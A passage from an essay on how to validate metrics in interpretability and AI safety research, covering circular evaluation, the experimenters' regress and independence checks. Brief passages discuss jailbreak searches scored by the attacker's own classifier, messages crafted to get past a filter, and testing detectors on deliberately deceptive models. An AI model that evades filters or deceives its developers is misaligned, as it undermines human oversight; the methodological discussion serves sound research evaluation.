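The same approach can correct a more suspicious procedure. Suppose researchers test whether group 1 has a higher average than group 2, but only after seeing that it does in their sample. With the usual threshold of 1.645 standard errors, they would get a false positive 10% of the time instead of 5%, because they have discarded the half of cases that pointed the other way. Raising the threshold to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5%. Devezer and colleagues call this correct conditioning, which means calculating the error rate for the procedure the researchers actually followed.

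Conditioning could also help with jailbreak searches. In the earlier example, a worthless attack that collected 50 responses per goal got a measured success rate of 64%, because the same classifier guided the search and counted the successes. A researcher who knew this could compare attacks against a baseline of 64% instead of zero. A score of 90% on 100 goals would be more than five standard errors above that baseline. But the researcher would need to know the classifier's false positive rate on the responses that the search produces, and few do.

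No correction can make a guaranteed result informative. The projection on the gender direction is zero whether or not other bias remains, so no threshold could separate the two cases. Devezer and colleagues themselves warn that a statistically valid test may have only a weak connection to the scientific question.

### When the metric is the goal

The conclusion in step 3 applies only when the claim goes beyond what the metric measures. Suppose a company wants to store a model's activations in less space. Each activation is 2,304 numbers of 16 bits, or 4,608 bytes. An SAE with 16,384 dictionary entries might describe an activation with 40 of them. Each of the 40 would need 14 bits to identify it and perhaps 8 for its weight, for a total of 880 bits, or 110 bytes, which is about 42 times smaller.

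If the SAE explains 85% of the variance, the company knows how much of the variation in the activations it has kept. A dictionary whose entries aren't the model's real features would be just as good if it had the same score. But if the company later feeds the reconstructed activations back into the model, it will care about the model's answers, and the metric will again be a substitute, because a small squared error may not preserve those answers.

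Similarly, if an attacker is searching only for a message that can get past a particular filter, the filter's verdict is the right measure of success. But that verdict can't establish whether the message is harmful.

### The experimenters' regress

If researchers want more than a good score on the metric, they need evidence for the shared assumption. The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that experiments alone could provide such evidence. Scientists judge whether a technique works by checking that its results are correct, but they often need a working technique to know which results are correct. Collins called this circle the *experimenters' regress*.

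His best-known case is the early search for gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars, but other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Whether those groups had built good detectors depended on whether there had been any waves to detect. Interpretability researchers face much the same difficulty. A good feature-finding tool finds the model's real features, but researchers would need a good tool to know what those features are.

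Weber's critics sent artificial pulses into the detectors, so that they knew what the analysis should find. Weber's way of analysing the data was worse than theirs at finding the pulses. This didn't settle the matter, since real gravitational waves might have had a different shape. The critics then analysed their own data in Weber's way and still found no waves, which was harder to explain away.

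In *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, Culp (1995) argues that experiments can break the regress. She accepts that scientists always need some theory to interpret raw data. But if several techniques depend on different theories and still agree, the result no longer depends on any one of those theories, even one that the whole scientific community accepts. *A new role for data in the philosophy of science* makes the related argument that data justify a claim only relative to a background theory, until scientists who started from different theories converge on the same view.

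Culp cites two techniques for reading DNA, both published in 1977, that illustrate the idea. Allan Maxam and Walter Gilbert used chemicals that cut DNA at particular letters of its code. Frederick Sanger's group copied the DNA with an enzyme and made the copying stop at particular letters. Two unrelated readings would agree on ten letters in a row only about once in a million tries, so long stretches of agreement are strong evidence that both techniques work.

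### How different is different enough?

The two DNA techniques are only partly independent, because both sort pieces of DNA by length in a gel. A piece that moved through the gel at an unusual speed could cause errors in both. Using both techniques can therefore address a doubt about the cutting chemicals, but not one about the gel.

Ritson and Staley discuss the philosopher Jacob Stegenga's objection that judgments about independence rest on background assumptions that are themselves uncertain. They accept that no general procedure can identify every problematic assumption. They require only that each alternative have at least one assumption that might be right if its counterpart in the original is wrong. By this standard, a metric can share many assumptions with a method and still be useful, as long as A is not one of them.

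Repeating a study without changing A does not meet even this standard. Devezer and colleagues simulated a study in which the true slope of a line was 20. The analysis ignored errors in one of the measurements and gave a 95% confidence interval of about 7.9 to 12.4. Researchers who repeated the mistake would tend to get the same wrong answer, and a larger sample would make them more confident in it. Devezer and colleagues connect this with Ian Hacking's view that mature laboratory sciences can become "self-vindicating" because scientists adjust their theories and instruments to each other.

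In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to measure how much of a score comes from the method used to obtain it. They recommended measuring at least two traits with at least two methods, as different from each other as possible, and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait–multimethod matrix*. Suppose researchers rate 50 chatbots for honesty and politeness, once with a language-model judge and once with trained people. They might get these (invented) correlations:

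| | Honesty, judged by model | Politeness, judged by model | Honesty, judged by people | Politeness, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, judged by model | (0.90) | | | |
| Politeness, judged by model | 0.55 | (0.92) | | |
| Honesty, judged by people | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Politeness, judged by people | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | (0.88) |

The figures in brackets show how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated. The correlation between the model and the people is 0.60 for politeness and 0.35 for honesty. Campbell and Fiske required such correlations to be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits.

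Politeness passes narrowly, because 0.60 is higher than every correlation between honesty and politeness. Honesty fails, because the model's honesty ratings correlate more strongly with its own politeness ratings (0.55) than with the people's honesty ratings (0.35). The model's honesty ratings may therefore largely reflect a general impression of each chatbot. Researchers who looked only at the 0.90 would have thought the honesty rating excellent.

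The matrix can also show whether the two methods are too similar. If people confused politeness with honesty, as the model seems to, the correlations of 0.20 and 0.25 would probably be much higher. But the matrix can reveal only confusions with traits it includes. If the model and the people both rated long answers as more honest, the correlation of 0.35 would rise and look like better evidence of validity, and nobody would notice the problem unless the matrix also included answer length.

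### Four marks of an independent metric

Researchers can't usually check directly whether a metric is independent, because they would need to know whether A is true. The arguments above suggest four signs to look for:

1. The metric uses information withheld from the method.
2. A null baseline scores badly on it.
3. Its verdict survives a change in its assumptions.
4. It predicts success in a task that somebody needs done.

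Ordinary accuracy tests are trustworthy because the classifier has no access to the test labels and can't simply search for the predictions that match them. Zhou and Shah point out that most metrics for explanations lack this protection, because an explainer has access to everything needed to compute its own score. Their test with planted words restored this protection.

Physicists using *blind analysis* choose which data to keep without seeing how the choice affects the result. Franklin mentions a search for two rare particle decays in which physicists analysed the data with and without blinding. The upper limits on how often the decays occur were 1.8 and 6.6 in 100,000 without blinding, and 1.5 and 5.2 with it, so blinding made little difference there. Blinding stops researchers from steering towards the answer they hope for, but it doesn't stop them from building A into the analysis. To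 prevent that, they have to withhold information that bears on A.

The drawback is that somebody must have this information and not use it to improve the method. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that tests with planted answers cover only the kinds of answer researchers can plant. The protection also fails if A shaped the hidden answer, for example when the planted features are all directions and the method looks for directions.

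A *null baseline* is usually cheap for explanations, where random word lists cost almost nothing, and expensive when each run means training a new network. If a baseline gets no high scores in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its chance of getting one is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The limit is 63% for three runs, 14% for 20, and 3% for 100. Scores that hardly vary between runs can justify more confidence than this, but three runs are still few.

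The choice of baseline matters as much as the number of runs. The most informative baseline satisfies C but lacks the target property. One example is removing a random direction from word vectors and then measuring bias along that direction. Random word lists are less informative about occlusion because they rarely satisfy C, since deleting random words seldom changes a verdict. A baseline can also make a useful metric look worthless by being too good, as with the partly frozen dictionaries, which could still learn.

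To test whether a result holds under a different assumption, researchers must change the metric and leave the method's output alone. In the toy embedding, debiasing moved "nurse" from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). Suppose a researcher derived the gender direction from other word pairs and got (0.8, −0.6) instead of (1, 0). If she used the new direction both to debias the words and to measure them, the projection would still be zero, and the result would look robust. If she measured the existing debiased vector along the new direction, she would get −0.48, half of the −0.96 that "nurse" had before debiasing.

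This kind of check makes results less precise. Suppose one explainer scores 0.80 and another 0.70, but replacing deleted words with a different filler can move either score by 0.15. The researchers can no longer say which explainer is better, unless the gap between them stays the same with every filler. A conclusion can also hold up under the check because the alternatives all share A, as when every metric deletes words but in a different way. And a conclusion can change without revealing a fault, since different ablations may test a circuit on different tasks.

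Researchers can reconsider a selection rule later only if they keep some of the data it would reject. The Large Hadron Collider produces about 800 million proton interactions a second, and its detectors can record about a hundred of them. Physicists use rules to select which ones to keep, but they also save a small unfiltered sample. Red teams could do this with responses too. If they keep only the ones that the attacker's classifier accepted, nobody can later apply a different judge to the rest.

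Success on a task that somebody needs done is the metric that depends least on a theory of explanations or features. Zhou and Shah call this demonstrable utility. They propose comparing people who have an explanation with people who don't, on tasks such as detecting that a model relies on irrelevant cues, checking it for unfairness or making decisions with its help. They also cite studies that cast doubt on whether current explanations help with any of these tasks.

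Such comparisons are slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in people's accuracy from 60% to 65%, a team would need about 1,470 independent decisions from each group, while a program can compute a deletion metric on thousands of texts. The result may also be hard to interpret. An explanation can fail to help because it is badly presented, or improve decisions without describing the model's reasoning, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting tool did.

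The most important tasks in safety research may be ones nobody has had to do yet. For example, a team that builds a tool to catch models that deliberately deceive their developers may have no confirmed case to test it on. The team would have to train a deceptive model, and the test result would then depend on how it trained the model to deceive.
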